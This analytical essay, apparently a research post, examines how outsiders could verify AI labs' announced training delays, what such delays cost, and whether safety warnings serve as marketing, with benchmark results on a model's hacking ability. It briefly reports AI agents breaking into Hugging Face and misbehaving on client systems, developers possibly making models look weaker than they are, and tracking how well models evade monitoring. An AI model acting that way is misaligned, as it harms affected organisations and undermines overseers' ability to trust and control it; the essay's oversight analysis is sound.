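Kaplan also warns that developers could easily cheat by changing their training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable. People who check companies' figures usually look for exaggeration. Under a loss limit, they would have to look for models that seemed weaker than they were, and they would probably have to keep the test text secret so that developers could not prepare for it.

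Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan therefore also wants developers to track how capable a model is once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

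Kaplan's charts also provide some evidence about Anthropic's November announcement. They include unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. This supports Amodei's statement that Anthropic was holding back new models, although the charts and the statement both come from Anthropic.

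A loss curve would be much worse at revealing a short training pause. At OpenAI's recent pace, six weeks of progress lowers loss by about 0.018, and ordinary differences between models could easily hide a change that small. Cotra and colleagues also plotted OpenAI's models by release date, which does not show when training started or stopped.

### Records of computing use

A training pause should be visible in a company's computing records. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the software that assigns work to them logs which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An evaluator with these logs could check whether Anthropic started a large run in November, and whether the chips went to safety tests, reinforcement learning or paying customers instead.

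Outsiders could not tell from a data centre's electricity use whether a company had postponed a training run. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. It would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. A company with a million such chips would need only 5% of them for the run, and could give them other work on the day it postponed it. Its total electricity use would hardly change. Many real runs are smaller. McCandlish disclosed in December that a single training run for most of the Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer.

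Even with full logs, an outsider could not always tell whether researchers were preparing for a postponed run, because they can prepare with hundreds of small experiments, and the same experiment may serve both safety and capability. The logs are most useful for checking whether a big run began.

No leading developer publishes such logs, but Anthropic has shown some of this information to an outsider. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR says Anthropic showed it how much computing the company used for each kind of training. METR has already used these records to rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. It finished that study a month before Amodei announced the delay, but the team now inside the company could presumably ask for the later records. Congress could also demand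 them, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic for what the company knows.

### Employees who know

A company that faked a pause would need many of its staff to keep quiet. Suppose 200 employees know the truth, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one talks is 87%, so if nobody does, the pause is probably real. But if fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak falls to 18%, and silence is very weak evidence that the pause is real.

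On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

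Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers passed on, whether OpenAI's agreement with METR covered it, and how the company had treated other people who broke the same rules. OpenAI has good reason to keep some information secret, since attackers could use a description of gaps in its monitoring. But it had also let outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, test that monitoring earlier in the year.

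Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who notices that a pause is not what the company described may now hesitate to tell METR. Clear permission in advance would help. Anthropic has given its staff something close to that by encouraging them to speak openly with the METR team, though this won't really be tested until an employee tells METR something embarrassing.

The law protects only some of these conversations. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a grave danger or a breach of the law. But it covers only employees who work on the most serious safety risks, and only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

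### When a false statement carries a penalty

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so the leading companies would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

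A developer that falsely claimed to have used a delay to fix a dangerous weakness could well be breaking this law. A false claim about the original launch date might not count, because it has little to do with risk. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Given McCandlish's disclosure, some of the Claude models people worry about may fall outside that definition, although McCandlish was describing single runs and the law adds later training to the total.

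The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. The code is backed by the AI Act, which is binding. If a developer gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This penalty does not cover false claims in a press release. A developer that withholds a model from the market may never have to file the report.

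Anthropic is also listed on the stock market, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Investors who sue under it generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei announced the delay. If the delay were invented, people who bought at the higher price could have a claim once the truth came out and the price fell. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to unlisted companies too.

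Specific statements are usually easier to challenge in court than vague ones. Courts often treat a sentence like "we take safety seriously" as advertising that no reasonable investor relies on. Saying that training will begin in January instead of November is a factual claim about the company's plans, and investors could challenge it if those plans never existed. A promise to resume when the company is "satisfied" falls in between. Investors would probably have to show that managers did not hold that opinion, or hid facts that undermined it. Regulators have already punished specific false claims about AI. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about how they used it.

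In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company's failure to disclose something violates Rule 10b-5 only if the omission makes another statement misleading. OpenAI's three weeks of silence after it resumed training in October might therefore have been lawful even for a listed company.

Amodei opposes weakening these general protections. He writes that a company should not escape liability for harm just because it complied with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This liability would apply if a model hurt someone, but nobody could use it to sue a company that merely exaggerated a delay.

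### What a government could confirm

A government could make a briefing checkable without revealing its test questions or what the model can do. After each launch or announced delay, it could publish a short statement that answered the same questions every time:

- When did officials first hear about the model, and when could they use it?
- Did they test the final version, and for how many days?
- Did the developer switch off its safeguards for them?
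- Did they report any problems, and did they test the repairs?
- Did they ask for the delay?

The last question would matter most. The public knew about the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI and reporters disclosed it. A company that wanted the credit for itself might not have disclosed it.

Even a statement this short could reveal that a model had passed the June order's classified threshold, if officials confirmed reviewing it as a "covered" model. They could avoid this by issuing the same statement for every model that a participating company showed them, covered or not. If they skipped some models, outsiders would start to draw conclusions from the missing statements.

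State officials could do something similar. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The office could confirm that it had received a summary, and which months the summary covered, without publishing the contents. That would be useful during a release delay, when the model's only users may be the company's own staff.

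A published fingerprint would suit the report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government about cryptographic weaknesses. The companies could publish a fingerprint of the document, and the NSA could confirm that it matched the copy on file. Once engineers had repaired the affected systems, the companies could release the document so that everyone could see what they had told officials and when.

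| Method | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Original dates, internal use, and how the company spent the time | Motives, or details that the company removes from the published findings | At Anthropic since October, but METR's published reviews cover risk and research speed, not the November delay |
| Published fingerprint of a plan | That a date or condition existed before the outcome | That the company meant to follow it | Not known for any release delay |
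| Loss curves | Long-term progress in pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning, or a short pause | OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, with no agreed limit |
| Computing logs | Whether a large training run began, and what the chips did instead | Whether small experiments served safety or capability | Anthropic has shown METR computing data in confidence |
| Employees | Almost any internal fact, if someone talks | That all is well when nobody talks | Informally, with limited legal protection |
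| Legal penalties | Nothing directly, but they make specific lies riskier | Vague assurances and most omissions | In California, the EU and US securities law |
| Standard government statement | Dates and depth of access, and who asked for a delay | What the company did out of officials' sight | No, though governments have published some individual test reports |

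## What a delay costs the developer and how much time it buys

An evaluator could confirm every date in Anthropic's account of its training delay and still not know how much the delay cost the company, and therefore how strong a signal it was. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", while the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

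### Six weeks against a competitor's lead

In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei compared the delay with the time separating developers. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

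Release dates in 2026 suggest that the two leading companies were even closer. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Chinese business journalist 潘 reports in *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before GPT-6 Astra. In November, Fable 5.2 came out eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic had launched any of these models six weeks later, OpenAI's competing model would have reached customers first.

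Starting training late may not delay the launch by as much, because staff can use the wait to prepare better or can shorten a later stage. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was going to use its computers for their later training anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by delaying. Amodei's statement that he moved the run from November to January implies otherwise, but confirming this would require Anthropic's internal schedule.

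### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project's model estimates how capable the leading AI is from the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. Research improves the algorithms, and its pace depends on how much programming gets done, how much computing is available for experiments, and how well researchers choose which experiments to run. As AI takes over the programming, and later the choice of experiments, each better AI speeds up work on the next. The forecasters are unsure of most of these quantities, so they run the model with many values and report the median result.

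In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) applied the model to Anthropic's delay and assumed that other research continued. This assumption explains most of the result. Suppose Anthropic's current models let it do research at 2 times the speed of unaided humans, and the next model would raise that to 2.1. During the six-week delay, Anthropic makes 84 days' worth of human progress instead of 88.2. Once it has the next model, it makes up the missing 4.2 days' worth in two days.

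These speeds are invented, but they show what the estimate depends on. If the next model would raise the speed from 2 to 3, the same delay would set Anthropic back 14 days. If Anthropic stopped all its research, it would lose the full six weeks. The setback would also be longer if progress depended mainly on large pretraining runs and only a little on the research between them. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

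Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a rule that would bar developers from pretraining better models for at least a few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capabilities research may gain more time than the six-week delay, because it recurs with every model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a much stricter rule, a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use for capabilities research.

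| Measure | Estimated postponement | What it postpones | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
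| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-reinforcing progress in AI | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The figures for the 14-day wait also depend on Anthropic keeping to it throughout the period of fastest progress, although Amodei has only called it an experiment.

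Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting periods would add less time than that. The mathematician Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the November essay he changed the 50 to 85.

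### Why both estimates can be right

Amodei compared the six weeks with a competitor's lead, whereas Lifland measured how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. A delay can lose a company customers to a rival without postponing those capabilities much. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, they may arrive just as soon whatever Anthropic does.

But the research that continues during the delay also reduces what Anthropic loses. The model it starts training in January will benefit from six more weeks of work on algorithms and data, so the delay may set Anthropic back technically by only a few days. If the delay is expensive, it will mainly be because Anthropic spends some weeks selling an older model against a competitor's newer one.

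### A rough estimate in dollars

Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, or $7.8 billion in six weeks. A release delay puts only part of this at risk, because customers keep paying for the existing models.

A six-week release delay would cost Anthropic about $780 million if the new model would have raised revenue by 10% from launch day, or about $390 million if it would have raised revenue by 5%. Both estimates assume that Anthropic never recovers the missed sales and that revenue otherwise stays at its third-quarter level.

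A more pessimistic estimate starts from Anthropic's revenue growth, which according to Fortune was about 47% over the previous quarter. If new models caused all of that growth, and a delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% below plan. Anthropic would lose roughly $1.25 billion in revenue every six weeks until its growth slowed or it caught up with the plan. These figures are all revenue, out of which Anthropic also has to pay for the computers that serve customers.

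Delaying training costs much less in the short term than delaying a release. Nobody was paying for Anthropic's next model in November, so the company lost no sales that month by not training it, and it could use the chips for something else. Even leaving 50,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost only about $150 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour.

The larger loss comes months later, if the launch slips too, when a growing company has more revenue to lose. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, six weeks of revenue would be about $16.8 billion two quarters later, and the 10% loss would be nearly $1.7 billion. This is probably too high, because growth was already slowing. Anthropic also has those months to make up the lost time. Executives who announce a training delay therefore commit the company to an uncertain cost, most of which would come later.

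In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but writes that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has little choice.

### Staff moved to safety work

The change in staffing may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had in recent months moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and protection against misuse. At the time of the announcement, it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

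Anthropic would have paid these people anyway, but it loses the capability research they would have done. That loss could continue long after January, and senior researchers are hard to replace. But some of the new work also helps the business. For example, better misuse classifiers would let Anthropic resume its paused launches, and better security protects its most valuable property. Anthropic could also quietly move people back, although an embedded evaluator would probably notice.

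Extra safety work can reduce danger even if it delays nothing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. In Gan's baseline case, doing this early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Both reduced probabilities are within one percentage point of those under the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

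Those percentages depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research pays off, and nobody knows the true rate. But they show why two or three days doesn't capture the full effect of Anthropic's measures. If 100 experienced researchers find a way to make the next model safer, it matters less that the model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

### What a delay can save

A delay can also save the developer money. According to Fortune, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A company short of chips may cut its spending by postponing a large training run, or it may serve customers with the chips it would have used for training.

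A delay may also prevent an accident. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. Parrack argues that a steadier pace could prevent such setbacks and so cause little or no overall slowdown.

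This is possible, but a six-week delay would have to prevent a lot of disruption to save as much time as it takes. It would do so if, for example, it removed a 50% chance of a twelve-week stoppage. OpenAI's two training halts were much shorter than twelve weeks, although its largest run was on hold for longer than either. The delay seems easier to justify if it also prevents lawsuits, lost contracts and harm to other people.

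The Chinese journalist 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化* that some investment-bank analysts made a similar argument about GPT-6.1 Astra. They thought withholding it made commercial sense for OpenAI, because a data leak or sabotage could have led to claims from customers, penalties and a lasting loss of trust. If they are right, a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision.

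### Did OpenAI lose customers?

OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in revenue when it slowed Astra in August. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time magazine article, put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) reported on August 18 that the gap was growing. The slowdown can hardly explain this, because OpenAI had announced it only eleven days earlier.

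Customers then adopted the delayed model quickly. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, cites figures from the expense-management company Ramp. In those figures, Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI about two weeks after its launch, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable.

潘 reports that OpenAI's share on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, reached about 65% in the first week of September, while Anthropic's fell to about 35%. The figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of the two companies' combined traffic. That traffic also includes requests from many people who were only trying a new product.

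The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering launching a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, a week after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down.

The delay may have cost OpenAI some revenue, since it might otherwise have gained the same customers some weeks earlier. But customers had few reasons to leave in the meantime. 爱范儿 noted in late August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released a new frontier model for nearly two months. The delay would probably have cost OpenAI more if Anthropic had launched one in mid-August.

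OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Sol to sell after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. 梁 reports that Sol nearly matched Astra at coding and using computers, for a fifth of the price. SoftBank invested another $10 billion in OpenAI on October 1, but it had probably committed the money earlier, so the investment is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

OpenAI may have briefly lost its technical lead because of the delay. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 169. Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on November 9 with 174, and Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it might have stayed ahead during those eight days, though Fable 5.2 could have beaten that model too.

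### Do delays help less careful rivals?

A developer that slows down alone gives its competitors time, and some of them may be less careful. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its general promise to pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development to how well security and institutions are coping. Amodei also wants to avoid falling behind because he thinks the leading company has the most power to pull others towards responsible practices.

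The objection is weak when applied to China and a six-week delay. Even if Anthropic lost the full six weeks, a lead of 6 to 12 months over China would shrink only to about 4.5 to 10.5 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal.

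Parrack argues that a lead is worth little if China can quickly steal it, so a delay that improves security may protect more of the lead than it uses up. He also estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, it could stop completely for six weeks and regain its original lead in about seven more. This assumes that American export controls keep limiting China's supply of chips.

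These replies would not justify a delay of several years. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China.

They also do little to help Anthropic against OpenAI, which has plenty of computing power and does not depend on copying Claude. OpenAI was also holding back models in the autumn of 2026, so Anthropic ran less risk than it would have if its rival had kept releasing them. A company that slows down alone next year may face more risk.

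Critics cannot easily argue both that Anthropic's delay was trivial and that it let a reckless competitor overtake the company. If the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, a rival's research gains only that much on it. The rival could still win customers during the wait and use the revenue to train its next model.

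## Whether the announcements work as marketing

The rough estimates of what a delay costs Anthropic leave out whatever the company gains by announcing it. Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion on November 30, the day Amodei published his essay about the training delay, according to 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026). The highest estimate of lost revenue was under $2 billion. The comparison proves little because other news also moved the shares that day, but it is consistent with critics' long-standing argument that warnings about AI benefit the companies that issue them.

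### The charges and the companies' replies

In September 2026, the technology blogger Rod Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was Anthropic's marketing department. Amodei had just published his first essay on slowing frontier AI development. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him. The company had also released a report on people misusing Claude. Trent was not surprised by any of this, and wrote, "It is the product."

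A restricted release makes it harder to dispel the suspicion that an announcement is marketing. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who accepted some of Anthropic's results but thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because the company was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The sceptic wanted to know under what conditions Mythos Preview had found software flaws and how much human help it had. Researchers had made much the same complaint about GPT-2.

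A company can profit from warning that its model is dangerous, whether the warning is exaggerated or accurate. Testing the model can reveal exaggeration, but not whether the company profits from an accurate warning.

Another charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulators to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Trent similarly writes that the word "frontier" works like a moat. The argument depends on fixed costs, which take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compulsory test costing $20 million per model would take a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company earning $100 million, but about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter.

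Anthropic answered Sacks by pointing out that the main duties in SB 53, which it had supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei has since asked for much stricter rules, modelled on those for aircraft. Outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release. That power would be limited to four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and would come with protections against political favouritism.

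A computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, which build on other companies' models, but it would still cover a company trying to catch up with Anthropic. An incumbent would most like to burden that kind of rival.

In October 2026 a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the terms were bad and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would reject. He thought Anthropic would settle for too little regulation, whereas Sacks thought it wanted too much. An incumbent benefits most from a law that is cheap for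 it to follow and expensive for newcomers, so both complaints are compatible with regulatory capture.

If Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, the plan had gone badly by June, when the government used export controls to force the company's own models off the market. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who favour light regulation, were not surprised by the dispute. But R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes them calling the order an "escalation of government intervention", whatever one thinks of Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

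Other critics object that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. They wanted attention on worker exploitation, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

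Anthropic can reply that it talks about present harms too. Its September report covered fraud and surveillance, and Amodei's policy essay discusses job losses and civil liberties at length. He wrote that he warns about unemployment so that governments and businesses can prepare, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom". Hacking by AI was also no longer hypothetical by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

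One piece of evidence does support the critics. The executive order that followed the alarm over Mythos Preview did not cover most of the harms on the 2023 list, although it also did not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which the companies themselves emphasise.

### Was Mythos Preview as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed?

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) compared this claim with all the public evidence Epoch's staff could find, and considered the two skills separately. An attacker needs both. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that mishandles the computer's memory, while exploiting it means working out the exact input that uses the mistake to take control of the machine.

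For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and plotted the scores of successive models over time. Mythos Preview arrived in April, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

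Some people had argued, on reasonable grounds, that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal Anthropic version and the stronger one that selected organisations received in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show which was better.

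The index depends partly on Anthropic. Many of its scores come from developers' own reports, and one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump is Anthropic's. That test is a collection of flawed financial programs that run on the Ethereum network. But another of the four belongs to the British government, and the gains on the other tests would still be large without Anthropic's.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because the available benchmarks are too easy to show which of the best models is better. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had made public. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but Anthropic was also giving the organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models. Companies that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws even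 with the tools they already had.

The reports of people who used the model also differ:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.
- In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.
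- The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it.

Curl is an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Many companies have never checked their software nearly as thoroughly. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. That could save security teams a lot of time, but it is less frightening than what many people took from the announcement.

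The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had private access to Claude Mythos Preview and no product to sell. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two simulated networks. One, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's systems, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

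AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete takeovers in "The Last Ones" | Complete takeovers in "Cooling Tower", the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
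| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones". The successes in "Cooling Tower" make a real difference more likely. Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

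These results refute the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, but they don't show that it needed to withhold the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which matched the first version of Anthropic's model that the institute had tested, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Perhaps the danger was smaller than the warnings suggested, or OpenAI's safeguards worked, or criminals needed longer to learn to use the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to criticism that his video about Mythos had been too alarmist, and said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities. That seems fair for the broad claim, but too sceptical about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

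### What the Mythos announcement brought in

Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public, and it gave the selected organisations free credits, so its direct revenue from the restricted release was probably small. But Mozilla, Amazon's cloud business and the security company Palo Alto Networks all published favourable accounts of the model. Such praise from large customers is valuable marketing for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

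On May 28, seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Associated Press' *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) linked the valuation to surging demand for Claude. Four days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock market listing. People who suspect that the announcement was part of a marketing campaign will find this timing suggestive.

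But the customers who drove that demand were paying for other models, since they could not use Mythos Preview. Its fame may have attracted some of them, but the valuation alone is not enough to measure that effect. An outsider would need Anthropic's weekly sign-ups before and after April 7, preferably with customers' reasons for joining, and would have to separate the effect of Mythos Preview's fame from that of Claude's growing usefulness at work.

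The publicity also hurt Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, gives a timeline of the company's previous six months, from Amodei's 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI to the government's order against its models. Stan thought no other AI company had done more to warn the public, or had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". A company that tells officials its technology can disrupt banks and power grids gives them a reason to intervene. Anthropic may not have foreseen how quickly they would, so the order is weak evidence of its motives in April. Any developer now considering a similar announcement can expect that officials may intervene.

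### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. Several things other than the delay could explain the rise, which at first sight is the clearest evidence that a delay can pay.

The shares had been volatile from the start. Anthropic sold them at $83 on November 19. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they briefly passed $111 that day before settling at around $97. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026). They had risen by about 11% on the Friday before the essay (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), so a recovery was under way before most investors could have read it.

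정 suggested that safety measures had strengthened trust in the company, but also that investors were buying shares that had looked cheap the week before. A 1.45% rise in the wider Nasdaq index also helped a little.

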